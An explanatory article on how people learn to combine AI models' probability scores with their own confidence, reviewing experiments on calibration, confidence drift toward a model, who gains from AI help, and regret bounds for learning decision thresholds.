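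Participants were far too confident at first. Cells they rated 90% likely to be blasts were blasts only about 65% of the time. After practice with the conservative display, this rose to about 77%. Both figures come from a curve the researchers fitted to participants' answers, and they leave aside a slight tendency to underrate blasts.

These participants seem to have learned to be less certain in general, rather than which cells to be less certain about. Hegeman and colleagues checked this by recalibrating everyone's answers mathematically, which would undo the effect of moving all answers towards 50% but leave some of the improvement from learning which cells were difficult. Very little improvement remained, and it was no greater among people who had seen probabilities than among those who had seen only categories. The researchers hadn't planned this check in advance, and it relies on comparing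 curves by eye.

Accuracy counts only whether an answer falls on the right side of 50%, so a general loss of certainty hardly affects it. The same change could matter a lot at other thresholds. By the fitted curve, cells to which a novice gives a 5% chance of being blasts before seeing the model are blasts about 30% of the time. After practice with the conservative display, a novice who saw the same evidence would give those cells about a 17% chance. Someone who orders further tests above 10% would then test these cells instead of dismissing them.

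The experiment didn't test such decisions, because participants never had to choose an action and the bonus was the same for errors in either direction. It also involved only novices, one very accurate model and a single session, so it can't show whether the improvement lasts or whether experts would benefit.

### When confidence drifts towards the model's

People may become more or less confident just by seeing how confident a model is. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to make 40 income predictions alone, then 40 with a model, then another 40 alone. The model was right 80% of the time and had an average confidence of 80.4%. Participants were right about 64% of the time without it. Their average confidence moved towards the model's while they worked with it, and afterwards stayed closer to the model's than it had been at the start. There was no significant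 difference between people who took the model's advice, shared the decision with it or only watched it decide.

While working with the model, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the model, so drifting toward its confidence level made their calibration worse. In the first stage, more confident participants were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.17), but this link almost disappeared in the later stages. Immediate feedback on each answer weakened this drift. Every participant worked with the model, so the experiment can't show how much their confidence would have changed with practice alone.

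Drift could explain why novices learned better from the conservative display than from the recalibrated one. A novice who is right 70% of the time should not copy the high confidence that is usually appropriate for a model that is right 94% of the time. For the same reason, the conservative display might harm an expert who was already too cautious.

A display that teaches well can be a bad choice for real decisions. Suppose a conservative display shows the square root of the true odds, so that the 1,000 patients' scores of 2%, 20% and 70% appear as 12.5%, 33% and 60%. A doctor who correctly applies a threshold of 10% will then treat everyone, raising the total cost from 378 to 858. Exaggerated advice, by contrast, helped people date paintings while they could see it, but might teach them to be overconfident. Hegeman and colleagues argue that the calibrated probability should remain available,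 and that designers should be open about any version they alter for teaching.

Drift also makes it harder to use people's confidence to decide whose answer to follow. In one version of the experiment by Li and colleagues, the system automatically used the participant's or the model's answer in each case, whichever had the higher confidence. Final decisions were less accurate when the participant was worse calibrated (a correlation of −0.43).

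### Who gains from a model's help

People with an accurate idea of their own ability tend to gain more from a model. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 732 participants judged whether the people in 160 photographs were over 21. About two-thirds of participants, chosen at random, saw an AI's probability for half of the photographs. The AI did better than about 94% of participants working alone, and seeing its probabilities raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%.

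The researchers measured each person's calibration as the gap between their average confidence and their accuracy on photographs without AI help. Among people of equal ability, each standard deviation of better calibration added about 1.4 points to the gain from the AI. They estimated that people with low ability and good calibration gained nearly 10 points, while those with high ability and poor calibration gained less than 3. More confident participants lost out more when the AI was right, and less confident participants lost out more when it was wrong.

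In a simulation, the AI reduced the gap between stronger and weaker performers by 34%, and perfect calibration would have increased the reduction to 61%. But the researchers randomised access to the AI, not calibration. Scores on a short intelligence test did not explain the result, but people who know their limits may differ in other ways, such as being more careful, so training someone to be calibrated might not give them the same advantage.

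*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* found a smaller effect among radiologists, about 0.5 points for each standard deviation of calibration. The effect was not statistically significant when the analysis used a more detailed measure of calibration, or when it included only assessments made with the patient's clinical history.

The main measure in both studies is also crude. Someone who is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer counts as perfectly calibrated, but cannot tell which answers are wrong. Knowing when to follow a model requires telling right answers from wrong ones.

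How much users could gain from learning this depends on the model. In the data from Kong and colleagues, online workers followed GPT-4o in about 70% of disagreements. A simulated rule that improved on the workers' answers followed it in about 92%. The same kind of rule made results worse with Llama, so teaching people simply to trust AI more would help with one model and could do harm with another.

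### How fast an ideal learner could improve

Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, work out how quickly anyone could learn the best way to combine a model's score with their own confidence. Suppose the user has H levels of confidence, the model gives B different scores, and the user makes T decisions, seeing the true outcome after each. Regret is the total expected payoff lost compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. However the user learns, regret in the worst case is at least proportional to

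√(H × B × T)

Each combination of a user's confidence and the model's score may need its own rule. In the card game with 703 players, the researchers grouped players' confidence into four levels, and most players saw a model with 13 possible scores, which gave them 52 combinations to learn about.

Learning is easier if the model is perfectly human-aligned, meaning that the outcome never becomes less likely as the score and the user's confidence rise. The user then needs only one cutoff for each level of confidence, or four in the card game, and each outcome is evidence about every possible cutoff at that level. A simple learning method can keep regret at most proportional to

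√(H × T × log T)

Without alignment, a model with four times as many different scores doubles the minimum worst-case loss. Alignment removes this dependence on the number of scores. Showing users a few categories would also reduce the loss, but would hide information. Even with alignment, learning is slow, because halving the average loss per decision takes roughly four times as many decisions.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the idea by running learning algorithms on recorded data from the card game and from the four tasks in which Vodrahalli and colleagues had exaggerated the advice. Except on the income task, algorithms built on the assumption that a higher score never makes the outcome less likely had lower regret than one that treated every combination separately, even though alignment was imperfect. The tests weighted both kinds of error equally.

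These algorithms remember every case, so the tests don't show how fast a doctor would learn. The theory also assumes that users see the outcome whatever they decide. A doctor who starts antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive does see it, but a lender who refuses a loan doesn't.

### Teaching the threshold itself

*Best-Classifier Feedback In Diagnostic Classification Training* comes closest to directly testing whether people can be taught a cost-based threshold. Participants sorted mammogram images into normal and cancerous, and earned more points for recognising a cancer than for recognising a normal image. Some then saw the true answer, while others saw the answer of the best classifier the researchers had identified, which was sometimes wrong. Those who saw the classifier's answers ended up with thresholds closer to the one that earns the most points than those who saw the true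 answers. Earlier experiments with simple artificial images had found the same effect.

These participants judged images by eye. No published experiment appears to have trained people to apply a cost-based threshold to a model's probabilities and then tested whether they could do it without help.

Such training would be easy to build. If the scores are calibrated and the hospital has decided how much harm to assign to each kind of error, a computer can immediately calculate the best decision for each patient. For a patient scored at 20%, it could show the doctor that the expected harm is 0.8 with treatment and 1.8 without it. The doctor would see that treatment was the right choice even if the patient turned out to be healthy, and wouldn't have to wait for a rare missed case to discover a bad threshold.

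A good test would change how harmful each kind of error is after the training, because a doctor who had only memorised a threshold of 10% would go on using it even if a missed case became twice as bad. The test should also include patients about whom the doctor has information that the model lacks. In the 20% group, patients without the worrying sign have a risk of only 4%, so feedback based on the score alone would wrongly correct a doctor who examined them and decided not to treat.
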